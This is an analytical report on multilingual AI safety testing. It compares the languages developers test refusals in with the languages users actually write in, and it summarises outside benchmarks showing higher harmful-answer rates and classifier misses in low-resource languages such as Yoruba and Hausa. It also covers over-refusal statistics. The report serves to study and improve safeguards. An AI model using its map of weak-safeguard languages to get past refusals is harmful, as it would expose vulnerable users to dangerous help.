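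This argument is persuasive for hacking, where the work is in code and a program marks the result, and fairly persuasive for general scientific reasoning. It is weaker for specific facts that appear mainly in Russian or Chinese sources, for example. A model may have learned such a fact but recall it less readily when the question is in English. An agent with web access may never find it if it searches only in English.

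Even a perfect upper limit on a model's capability wouldn't establish a limit on uplift, because the same answer helps someone more if they have fewer alternatives. It also wouldn't show whether the safeguards work. Developers now release models that they believe would be dangerous without safeguards. For those models, the urgent question is often whether the classifiers catch a request in Bengali, and English capability tests don't measure that.

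### What would settle it

A developer could test the shared-ability argument by giving a helpful-only model the same tasks in English and several other languages. Hacking would be the easiest ability to test first. If Anthropic repeated its 410 ExploitBench runs with Hindi instructions, it could detect a difference of about seven percentage points, assuming the runs are independent. Similar scores would support using English as an upper limit for hacking, while a clearly higher score in any other language would refute it.

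For scientific knowledge, the most informative questions would be harmless ones whose answers appear mainly in non-English sources, such as details of an old industrial process described only in Soviet journals. If the model answered equally well in English and Russian, there would be much less reason to worry about hidden knowledge. Outside researchers could write these questions and publish the results because the questions would be harmless. Measuring uplift would still require trials comparing people who have the model with people who have only a search engine in their own language.

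A developer could test the safeguards separately by sending the same prompts in each language to the bare model and to the full product. If harmful answers appeared only without the classifiers, the model would be weak in that language and the classifiers would be catching its failures. If they appeared in both cases, both layers would have failed. If the bare model refused everything, the comparison would reveal little about the classifiers, so the developer would also have to run them in front of a helpful-only model. If they missed none of 300 harmful prompts in a language, the developer could be reasonably confident that they miss fewer than 1% of similar prompts. The developer could publish the miss rate for each language without revealing any prompts, but a poor score would show attackers which language to target, so it would be sensible to fix the weakness first.

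## In which languages are the models used, and how many of those are tested?

Anthropic tests Claude with harmful requests in seven languages, which leaves out at least 13 of the 20 languages that people use most on Claude.ai. The 13 include Portuguese, Indonesian and Dutch, and very probably Spanish, Japanese and German. Claude is the easiest model to check because Anthropic names its test languages and has published research on the languages its customers write in. OpenAI has published better figures on use, but it doesn't name its test languages, so those figures can't be compared with its testing.

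### How much use is in other languages

More than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, reports that an OpenAI executive said at a New York event in November that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users. If OpenAI's June figure of more than half still holds, over 600 million people a week write to ChatGPT mainly in a language other than English.

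OpenAI counts adults with individual accounts who sent a message in the past seven days. It assigns each person only the language they use in the most messages. A student in Lagos who writes 60% of her messages in English and 40% in Yoruba would count as an English user. This method misses a lot of occasional use, so the share of people who sometimes write in a language other than English must be higher than the headline share.

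Some fairly small languages now have many ChatGPT users. Among languages with at least a million active users, OpenAI found that Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage growth in their share of users since July 2023. A million people is about 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, so a language with that many would barely appear in a random sample of conversations.

In one week in December 2025, Anthropic had a version of Claude interview 80,508 Claude users, who came from 159 countries and spoke 70 languages. The seven tested languages are therefore at most a tenth of those in which people use Claude. The users volunteered, so the interviews don't measure how common each language is.

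### What the developers offer

Anthropic doesn't limit Claude to a fixed list of languages. Its *Multilingual support* page for software developers states that Claude works in "most world languages that use standard Unicode characters". Unicode gives a numerical code to each character in nearly all writing systems, so this covers most languages that people can type. Anthropic advises developers to test the languages they need.

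The same page gives exam scores for 15 languages, including English, each as a percentage of the model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 gets at least 98.5% of its English score in every language, including Yoruba. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, falls to 87.0% in Yoruba. The 14 languages other than English are the same 14 in which OpenAI published its own exam scores.

Anthropic excluded exam questions that its safety classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, which made up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score. Every language gets the same exam, so the number of blocked questions in each could indicate how sensitive the classifiers are in that language. If they blocked 20 questions in English and only five in Yoruba, they would probably be less sensitive in Yoruba. Anthropic could publish these counts without running new tests. The counts would be a crude measure, since the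 questions are harmless and every block is a false alarm, but they would cover at least eight languages for which the Fable 5.1 card has no safety results.

OpenAI published its announcement of GPT-6 Astra in Hindi, Filipino and Lithuanian, among other languages. The translations show that the company wants customers who read those languages, though they aren't a promise that the model works well or safely in them. In the model's system card, OpenAI doesn't name a human language for any safety test.

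### The comparison for Claude

The list of common languages comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026), which examines 309,815 conversations in the 20 languages people use most on Claude.ai. Its text names eight of the 20: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, Hindi, Indonesian, Portuguese and Russian.

The harmful-request tests for Claude Fable 5.1 include five of those eight languages: Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Russian. The other two tested languages, French and Korean, are very probably in the top 20 as well. Since the tests cover only seven languages, they leave out at least 13 of the top 20.

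Spanish, Japanese and German are very likely to be in the top 20 too. Spanish is the leading language after English on ChatGPT, and Claude's users are unlikely to be so different that it falls outside the top 20. There is some direct evidence for Japanese. *Clio* (2024), a paper on Anthropic's tool for finding patterns in conversations without people reading them, lists Japanese among the languages whose speakers use Claude differently.

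The table combines the two lists with the exam scores, which are percentages of each model's score in English.

| Language | In Claude.ai's top 20? | In the harmful-request tests? | Exam, Fable 5.2 | Exam, Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Yes | Yes | 100 | 100 |
| Arabic | Yes | Yes | 99.6 | 96.6 |
| Chinese | Yes | Yes | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| Hindi | Yes | Yes | 99.4 | 96.6 |
| Russian | Yes | Yes | not listed | not listed |
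| French | Very likely | Yes | 99.6 | 97.7 |
| Korean | Very likely | Yes | 99.6 | 97.0 |
| Portuguese | Yes | No | 99.4 | 98.1 |
| Indonesian | Yes | No | 99.4 | 97.1 |
| Dutch | Yes | No | not listed | not listed |
| Spanish | Very likely | No | 99.8 | 98.1 |
| Japanese | Very likely | No | 99.5 | 97.4 |
| German | Very likely | No | 99.5 | 97.4 |

Claude's ability in a language doesn't explain whether Anthropic tests it. Haiku 5.5 does slightly better on average in Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, German and Indonesian than in the tested languages other than English. All five have plenty of digital text, so Claude may well refuse harmful requests in them about as reliably as it does in French, but the Fable 5.1 card has no results to confirm this.

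Counting languages probably makes Anthropic's coverage look worse than it is, because English is likely to account for a large part of Claude's use. The study doesn't measure how large, since the researchers deliberately took about the same number of conversations in each language. Suppose that half of all conversations were in English and the other 19 languages shared the rest equally. The seven tested languages would then cover about 66% of use, though they are only 35% of the list. If Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese and German, which are all untested, made up 30% of use and the remaining 15 languages split the last 20%, coverage would fall to 58%.

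Anthropic could replace these guesses with real shares, because it must have counted conversations by language to find the top 20. It also has enough material to write realistic tests. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* dates the conversations to two weeks in May 2026. Dividing the sample by 20 gives roughly 15,000 conversations per language, so even the least common of the 20 supplied about that many in those two weeks. Anthropic could use the same privacy-preserving tool to learn what Dutch speakers ask Claude before writing a Dutch test set.

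### How Claude's answers differ between languages

The same study is also evidence that Claude behaves somewhat differently depending on the language. Anthropic chose conversations with no single right answer, such as a request for feedback on a business plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then marked which of 339 values, such as accuracy, encouragement or harm reduction, appeared in each answer. Anthropic used a statistical technique to find which values tended to appear together, and adjusted for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

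The study found that Claude was most cautious in English and most deferential in Arabic. Caution here includes warning about risks and guarding against harm, while deference means going along with what the person wants. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, and most inclined to challenge assumptions in English and Russian. Anthropic points out that a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who ask for feedback on identical business plans could form different opinions of how good the plan is.

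A model that is more deferential in Arabic might also be easier to talk into something harmful in Arabic. The study is only weak evidence for this, because the conversations weren't harmful requests and the balance between caution and deference was one of the two traits that varied least between languages. Together, the four traits explain only about 15% of the variation between conversations. The Decoder also raises the problem that a Claude model did the grading. Anthropic checked for bias by translating 800 conversations into eight languages, but could not rule it out completely.

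Elsewhere in the study, Anthropic writes that its system-card tests already find differences between languages in how Claude handles sensitive requests. The Fable 5.1 card doesn't show these differences because it combines its seven languages into one rate. The outside summary of the Mythos Preview card described the differences as minimal, which seems to conflict with Anthropic's remark, though both could be true if the differences are small.

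Anthropic suggests that training Claude to express consistent values may work better in languages with abundant data. If so, the seven tested languages are a poor guide to the rest, because all seven have plenty of data. Claude's behaviour would tend to differ most from what Anthropic intended in languages Anthropic doesn't test, perhaps ones outside the top 20.

### The other developers

OpenAI doesn't list the languages it tests, so ChatGPT's main languages can only be compared with other companies' lists. The three most used after English are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Anthropic's tests include only Arabic of the three, xAI's include Arabic and Spanish, and neither company names Portuguese. OpenAI may well test in all three, since it bases its prompts on real traffic and described them in 2025 as multilingual. If the prompts follow that traffic closely, Spanish and Portuguese should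 be among the best-covered languages, which OpenAI could confirm in its next system card.

The languages xAI tests Grok in are known, but figures on the languages people write to it in are missing. Testing in Japanese looks sensible if Grok is popular in Japan, for example, but checking that would require those figures. Google's model cards don't name any test languages, so even a complete breakdown of Gemini's users by language wouldn't be enough for a comparison.

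Meta and DeepSeek can count messages to their own websites, but they can't tell which languages people use when they run the companies' open-weight models on their own computers. That gives both developers good reason to test widely, as DeepSeek did by testing R1 in 50 languages.

### What the usage figures leave out

Most published figures on AI use are by country. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (updated October 2026) breaks down ChatGPT use by country, age and type of first name, but not by language. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* (2025), the third edition of Anthropic's Economic Index covers Claude use by country and US state. Coding was the largest category of use worldwide in that edition, and programmers in many countries write their prompts in English.

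Usage figures by country are a better guide to language in some places than in others. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that Peru, Uruguay and Costa Rica climbed furthest in its ranking of countries by messages per person in the second quarter of 2026. Nearly all of the new messages from Uruguay are presumably in Spanish. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first in the world for AI use, at 70.1% of working-age people. The country's official language is Arabic, but most residents are foreigners, many from South Asia, so much of that use could be in English, Hindi, Urdu and Malayalam.

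India matters most because it has more weekly ChatGPT users than any other country. An OpenAI executive gave this ranking in an interview with an Indian newspaper, summarised in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). OpenAI reported over 100 million weekly users there in February, and the executive later said the Indian audience had doubled since January, without giving a total. Yet Hindi was not among the three leading languages after English in OpenAI's June figures.

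Many Indians probably write to ChatGPT in English, and the rest use Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu and other languages. Some Hindi may also go uncounted, because a program that identifies languages could easily label a romanised or code-switched message as English, and each user is counted under only one language. Safety in Hindi could therefore matter to many more people than a ranking of languages would suggest. Anthropic advises developers to submit text in its native script for the best results, which suggests that Claude handles romanised Hindi less well, and people typing quickly on a phone are unlikely to have read that advice.

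These figures mostly leave out use through the API. If a bank in São Paulo builds a customer-service assistant on an OpenAI model, its customers' Portuguese messages don't count as ChatGPT use. OpenAI acknowledges that excluding company accounts and its coding tool probably understates business and technical use. India is again a large part of what is missing, since OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* places it among the top five countries for API users. Anthropic's ranking of 20 languages likewise covers only Claude.ai.

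This gap is unfortunate because Claude Fable 5.1 was more likely to give harmful help in Anthropic's API tests than in its tests with the claude.ai instructions. If API customers use a different mix of languages from Claude.ai visitors, a test list based on Claude.ai traffic could miss languages that are common on the API, the less protected product.

### Languages with few users so far

Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that people use AI less in countries where most people speak a low-resource language, such as Malawi and Laos, even after adjusting for income and internet access. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (2025), a Microsoft research paper, notes that frontier models perform poorly in these languages because there is so little data.

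Adjusting for income and internet access doesn't account for differences in schooling and the kinds of work people do, either of which could make demand for chatbots lower in Malawi and Laos than in richer countries. But more recent evidence also suggests that language affects use. Microsoft attributes part of the growth in AI use in Asia in the first quarter of 2026 to models getting better at Asian languages, with the most growth in South Korea, Thailand and Japan. Worldwide, the share of working-age people who use AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% that quarter.

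If people start using AI once it works in their language, a test list based on past use will always be somewhat out of date. Fable 5.2 already scores almost as well in Yoruba as in English, which mostly removes one obstacle to using it in Yoruba for people who have access to the best model. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT has grown fastest, in relative terms, in Africa and Asia and in less developed countries. A developer that tests a language only once it reaches its top 20 could leave millions of new users with safeguards untested in their language.

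Chichewa, the most widely spoken language in Malawi, is one of the 42 languages in the exam that Anthropic gives Claude. Anthropic can therefore see when Claude becomes good enough in Chichewa for people to start relying on it. That would be a good time to add harmful requests in Chichewa to its safety tests, before people start using Claude in the language.

### What should the tested languages match?

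A developer that wanted to protect as many of its current users as possible would test the languages they use most. For Anthropic, that would probably mean adding Spanish, Portuguese, Japanese, German and Indonesian, which would raise its coverage of the top 20 from seven languages to 12. All five have many professional translators, so cost is probably not a serious obstacle.

Choosing which languages to test by number of speakers would give a different list. Dutch is in Claude's top 20, but Bengali has roughly ten times as many speakers. The arguments for testing Bengali are that it would be fairer and that Bengali speakers are likely to become a larger share of users. But a developer with a fixed budget would have to spend less on its current users to test for people who don't use its product yet.

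Severity matters too, because the same mistake can do more damage in some places than in others. Myanmar has been in a civil war since 2021, and a convincing false rumour in Burmese could get people killed, whereas a similar rumour in Dutch would more likely lead to a newspaper correction. A list of test languages based on severity might put Burmese ahead of Dutch or Italian, although far fewer people use most chatbots in Burmese than in Italian. Severity is hard to judge consistently, and a developer in San Francisco may judge it badly without local advice.

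Testing a language well requires prompts that fit the people who speak it. *Clio* found that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to be about care for elderly people. A good Japanese test might therefore include a tired carer who asks how to sedate a confused parent without telling a doctor. A set of prompts translated from English could easily leave out elder care.

The languages used for deliberate misuse are the hardest to predict, because an attacker will look for one in which the model is capable and its safeguards are weak. Fable 5.2 is capable in every language in Anthropic's published table, so the attacker's choice among them would depend on where its safeguards are weak, which only safety tests can show.

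A developer could run a small screening test in many languages instead of choosing one of these lists, and save its larger tests for the languages with the most users or the highest stakes. Suppose Anthropic sent 50 harmful requests in each of the 42 languages in its exam, or 2,100 in all, and looked more closely at any language with eight or more failures. If Claude failed a quarter of the time in some language, the screen would catch it about 95% of the time. A language with a true failure rate of 5% would trigger a false alarm about once in 300 tries. The screen would find languages where Claude failed to refuse most harmful requests, but it would miss moderate weaknesses, and its results would depend on decent translations and a grader that can read the answers.

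## What do outside tests find in other languages?

In recent outside tests, the best Claude, GPT and Gemini models give harmful help in African languages about as rarely as in English, or slightly more often. A smaller Claude model gives it more than twice as often. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 failed to refuse harmful requests far more often in low-resource languages than in English.

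Tests since then have found more harmful answers, more wrong refusals, and answers that are harmless only because the model handles the language badly. A single safety score tends to mix these three problems together.

Outside tests are usually a release or two behind the newest models. None of the tests below covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Argon. The newest models they cover include GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

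### Harmful answers in African languages

*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in English and ten African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yoruba and isiZulu. The researchers used xAI's Grok 3 to invent situations set in particular African countries and write two harmful and two acceptable requests for each. Software translated the requests and native speakers corrected the translations, producing about 2,000 requests per language. The English requests describe the same situations, so the comparison isolates the effect of language.

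An automated grader, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 2,500 answers from each model on how safely they handled the request. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while Gemini 3.6 Flash averaged 82.7 and 87.8. These averages don't show what share of answers were harmful. Because an OpenAI grader might favour an OpenAI model, the gap between languages is more informative than the gap between companies. Small open-weight models did far worse. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for example, averaged 32.2 in the African languages and 76.0 in English.

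The same researchers tested how well safeguard classifiers sort the requests into harmful and acceptable. Nearly half of the classifiers had F1 scores of 53.1 or lower in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while others tended to flag harmless ones. The commercial chat models made far fewer mistakes of both kinds, so a company that adds one of these classifiers to a good model may gain little protection in Hausa.

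*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) separated harmful answers from useless ones. It used 543 harmful requests in English and in each of seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, isiXhosa and Yoruba. Of these, 100 came from an existing English benchmark and kept their Western references. Another 100 were the same requests with African names and institutions. People in Nigeria wrote the remaining 343 about local harms, such as forging West African school exam results. Native speakers corrected machine translations of all 543.

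An automated grader, GPT-4.1, labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or off-target. An off-target answer usually meant that the model had misunderstood. The table gives percentages of answers. The figures for African languages are averages across six languages and exclude isiXhosa.

| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Off-target, English | Off-target, African |
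|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 | 7.5 | 80.7 | 79.9 | 8.4 | 12.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4 | 10.8 | 83.2 | 63.4 | 7.3 | 25.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 | 32.6 | 81.0 | 43.4 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 | 9.3 | 90.7 | 83.1 | 3.5 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 | 2.4 | 76.0 | 53.6 | 21.9 | 44.0 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 61.1 | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| Average of all 16 models | 15.8 | 17.2 | 78.1 | 62.7 | 6.1 | 20.1 |

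On average, refusals fell by about 15 percentage points outside English, but harmful answers rose by only 1.4 points. Most of the lost refusals became off-target answers. Some of those may be deliberate redirection rather than failures to understand the language, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave off-target answers to 21.9% of requests even in English.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models, did far worse in some languages than in others. On the 100 requests that kept their Western references, it gave harmful answers to 2% in English, 11% in Swahili, 47% in Chichewa and 58% in Yoruba. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 requests. Anthropic has since released Haiku 5.5, which may do better.

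OpenAI's newer model gave far fewer harmful answers than its older one to the same 100 requests. GPT-4o's answers were harmful 3% of the time in English and an average of 15% of the time across the seven African languages. For GPT-5.2, the rates were 1% and about 3%.

For the strongest models, the subject of the request mattered more than the language. In English, Opus 4.8 gave harmful answers to 2% of the requests with Western references and 11% of the versions with African references. It gave harmful answers to 19.8% of the requests written in Nigeria when they were in English, and to about 12% when they were in African languages. These requests are harder because the researchers removed those that GPT-5.2 easily refused. A developer that only translates its English prompts would miss this weakness in every language, including English.

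Native speakers labelled answers to 50 of the harmful requests in six African languages and judged 25.7% of GPT-5.2's answers harmful, a higher rate than the automated grader found. They didn't grade English answers, so their labels can't show whether the gap with English is also larger.

### Answers that are harmless because they are poor

Azime and colleagues also had their grader score the language quality of each answer. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 99.0 in English and 86.2 in the African languages, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 93.3 and 69.0, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 20B scored 53.7 and 6.4. The researchers use the term "incidental non-assistance" for a poor answer that just happens not to help. They found it often enough to warn that testing only for refusals may overestimate safety.

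Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, measured models' understanding directly. They collected 400 harmful requests in English, adapting 172 from existing sets and writing 228 about Nigeria. A native Yoruba-speaking linguist corrected a machine translation into Yoruba, and a native speaker translated the requests into Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Native speakers then judged whether each answer was harmful and whether the model had understood the request. The results come from about 120 answers per model in each language, and the models are fairly old.

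| Model | Harmful, English | Harmful, Yoruba | Harmful, Pidgin | Understood, English | Understood, Yoruba | Understood, Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |
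| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |

Qwen3 32B gave harmful answers least often in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the Yoruba requests and refused 1%. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, it gave harmful answers about twice as often as in English. A later version that is better at Yoruba could therefore give harmful answers in it more often.

Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly everything and gave harmful answers no more often in Yoruba or Pidgin than in English. GPT-4o Mini gave harmful answers more than twice as often in Yoruba as in English, and its refusals fell from 47% to 1%. It scored oddly low for understanding English, possibly because it often refused in a single stock sentence, which gives a grader no evidence that it understood the request.

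Refusals can also rise without a model being safer. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) tested two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on long harmful requests framed as role play. Refusal rates were higher in Bengali than in English, by 27.8 points for Llama and 41.1 for Qwen. Answers that weren't refusals were also less harmful outside English, with harm scores falling from 73 to 51 on a 100-point scale for Llama and from 73 to 55 for Qwen. The researchers think the models were worse at following the long role play, not better behaved. They also cut answers off at a fixed number of tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), which removed more text in languages that need more tokens, so the cutoff caused some of the fall in harm scores.

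This makes it hard to interpret studies that count only refusals. *LSR* (Faruna, 2026) found that refusals fell from about 90% in English to between 35% and 55% in four target languages, with requests phrased as a native speaker might phrase them. But Anyanwu and colleagues point out that the study covers one model and a small set of prompts, and doesn't check whether the model understood them. Some of the responses that replaced refusals could be harmful and others nonsense.

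### Wrong refusals

The evidence on wrong refusals is mixed, and the tests in African languages don't show an increase. Akinode and colleagues also used 100 acceptable requests that sound like harmful ones, such as asking for help getting an edge in online exams. The African figures below are averages of the separate results for six languages.

| Model | Answered, English | Answered, African | Refused, English | Refused, African | Off-target, English | Off-target, African |
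|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 24% | 72% | 59% | 12% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38% | 30% | 46% | 42% | 16% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 38% | 41% | 24% | 12% | 39% |

All three models wrongly refused less often in the African languages than in English. Claude still gave fewer useful answers, because its off-target answers rose by more than its refusals fell. Counting only refusals would have made Claude look more helpful in the African languages than in English.

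The refusal rates are far higher than in Anthropic's own over-refusal tests, where they were close to zero for Fable 5.1. The researchers chose requests that closely resemble harmful ones, so their rates don't represent ordinary use.

*HealMed* (2026) found almost no refusals of medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% of them, and Gemini 3 Flash declined none. The older GPT-4o declined 0.44%, with its highest rates in Swahili (1.5%) and Zulu (2.0%). These results suggest that current GPT and Gemini models are very unlikely to flatly refuse a medical question in Zulu, but they don't show whether the answers are right.

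*IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) tested ten models in 12 South Asian languages, which over 1.2 billion people speak. Some models refused too many harmless requests in low-resource scripts, while others gave unsafe answers. The share of answers rated safe varied by more than 17% across languages.

One outside study found that verdicts on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. If this means agreement in all 12 languages at once, a model that gave its usual verdict 84% of the time in each language, independently, would produce about the same figure. That would still be poor consistency, but far from random.

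### Results in more widely used languages

Safety gaps between languages are often small when the languages have plenty of text. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese, with 670 prompts in each language. GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the prompts, and a model from Alibaba's Qwen family translated them. A grader scored each response 1 for a refusal, 0.5 for a partial or evasive answer and 0 for full compliance.

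The published comparison is between English and an average of all four languages. That average includes English, which makes the gap look smaller, so the last column below leaves English out.

| Model | English | Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
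| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored considerably worse outside English, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3.2 scored slightly better. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored a perfect 1.00 in every language because filters on the companies' APIs blocked every prompt before it reached the model. Their scores therefore show that the filters work in all four languages, but don't measure how the models would respond. The test contains no acceptable requests, so it can't show whether the filters would block those too.

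The Haiku result is useful because Anthropic's seven test languages don't include Spanish, Japanese or Portuguese. The model lost only about 0.03 points in these three languages, despite doing so badly in Yoruba. The prompts and graders differ, but the contrast suggests that good results in widely used languages are a poor guide to results in low-resource ones.

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested older models with 45,000 entries in 12 languages. Some entries came from online forums and social media in the language itself, some were translated from English, and some were translations that the researchers adapted to local culture. Adaptation took a lot of work. In a sample of Bengali entries, 71% had errors after plain machine translation, and several rounds of correction cut that to 12%.

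The table gives each model's vulnerability score, where lower is better. The score combines how often the model gave unsafe answers with how well it recognised harmful content in multiple-choice questions, so it isn't a rate of harmful answers.

| Language | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 15.6 | 14.0 | 28.7 |
| Arabic | 18.9 | 7.0 | 34.5 |
| Bengali | 24.5 | 24.0 | 31.3 |
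| Chinese | 27.6 | 23.5 | 33.6 |
| Czech | 16.2 | 14.5 | 32.1 |
| Hungarian | 30.5 | 28.3 | 30.2 |
| Korean | 28.2 | 20.1 | 34.3 |
| Malay | 19.9 | 26.6 | 30.4 |
| Russian | 16.5 | 8.2 | 34.5 |
| Serbian | 19.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |
| Thai | 18.6 | 5.9 | 33.6 |
| Vietnamese | 18.7 | 6.1 | 26.8 |

Claude scored better in Arabic and Thai than in English, but Ning and colleagues found that it was also oversensitive in those languages, so some of its apparent safety came from excessive caution. GPT-4o and Claude both did poorly in Hungarian, Korean and Chinese. The test entries differ between languages, so the sets in those three may be harder.

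*LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2024) tested models with the same 15,000 prompts in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish. Translation software produced several translations of each prompt, and another program picked the best. GPT-4o's answers were safe 97.8% of the time in English and between 96.8% and 98.3% of the time in the other four languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash's rate ranged from 97.5% to 98.2%, with English near the top.

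These averages don't show the large gaps between languages that other models have on particular subjects. Llama 3 answered every English request about tax crime safely, but only 68% of the Italian ones. English isn't always the safest language. Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 55% of English requests for propaganda and 97% of German ones.

The researchers also checked whether each prompt got the same verdict in all five languages. For GPT-4o, 95.5% did. If its failures in each language were unrelated, only about 89% would have matched, so GPT-4o tends to fail on the same prompts in every language. The researchers treat the other 4.5% as a sign of inconsistent safety, but some of those mismatches are probably due to chance, since the models' answers can vary even when the same prompt is repeated in English.

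### Which languages researchers study

Outside researchers mostly study the languages that developers already test. In the datasets that Krasnodębska and colleagues reviewed, the ten most common languages after English are Chinese, French, Italian, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, German, Korean and Portuguese. The list includes all six non-English languages in which Anthropic tests Claude with harmful requests. It doesn't include Japanese or Indonesian.

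The datasets cover 111 languages, but many languages appear in very few of them. Chinese appears 22 times, while Burmese, Tagalog and Nyanja (another name for Chichewa) appear once each. About 85% of the datasets include an Indo-European language, and roughly a fifth include one from the Niger-Congo family, such as Swahili or Yoruba. The review covers papers up to June 2025, so it misses the African tests of 2026, which have filled some of the gap.

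In 2025, Yong and colleagues surveyed nearly 300 papers from the main computational linguistics conferences. They found that researchers rarely study a language other than English on its own, and that papers about English often don't document the language tested.

Industry benchmarks started with a similar set of languages. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, launched its AILuminate safety benchmark in English in December 2024 and announced versions in French, Chinese and Hindi. Anthropic already tests Claude in all four languages, so the benchmark would provide an independent check but wouldn't add any languages.

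Governments have tested a wider range of languages, including ten in the joint test by AI safety institutes. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) also ran a red-teaming challenge in which over 350 participants from nine Asian countries elicited more than 1,000 stereotypes from AI models. The participants were trying to make the models fail, so that total isn't a failure rate. It also can't show whether the models did worse in Asian languages than in English.

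## Why does safety training carry over to some languages better than others?

Safety training carries over fairly well between languages with plenty of text in a model's training data, but badly to languages with very little. Good results in Anthropic's seven languages are therefore decent evidence of safety in Portuguese but weak evidence of safety in Yoruba. The pattern has exceptions, including several models that are least safe in English.

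### Where a gap can arise

Developers build a model in two main steps. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it in English and a few other languages. In safety training, examples of good and bad answers teach the model to refuse harmful requests. If the pretraining text contains little Hausa, the model may never link the Hausa word for a poison to what it has learned about that poison in English.

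The safety examples are mostly in English too. According to *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), examples in other languages are hard to get because native speakers who can write them are expensive and language models often refuse to translate harmful prompts.

A model also has to recognise that a translated request is harmful, which it can fail to do even in a language it understands well.

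Safeguard classifiers can also have gaps, as WildGuard does in Arabic. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into clusters of similar languages and trains a classifier on one or two well-resourced languages from each, 13 in total. The classifier is meant to cover all 100, which depends on safety training carrying over within each cluster.

### Pretraining or safety training?

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which step causes the gap. They used Llama 2 because Meta had released it both with and without safety training. They also trained the version without safety training on safety data they had translated into five high-resource and five low-resource languages. The table shows the share of harmful answers, leaving out irrelevant ones.

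| Version of Llama 2 | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 77.4% | 80.4% |
| With training on translated safe answers | 57.4% | 70.6% |
| With reinforcement learning as well | 66.0% | 78.0% |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% |

The gap grew from three points before safety training to between 12 and 21 points afterwards. The researchers balanced the safety data across languages in their own versions of the model, so a shortage of safety examples can't explain the gap in those versions. They concluded that the model had seen too little text in languages such as Igbo to learn from the safety examples in those languages.

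Reinforcement learning made things worse for a related reason. It relies on a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. The study's reward model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing.

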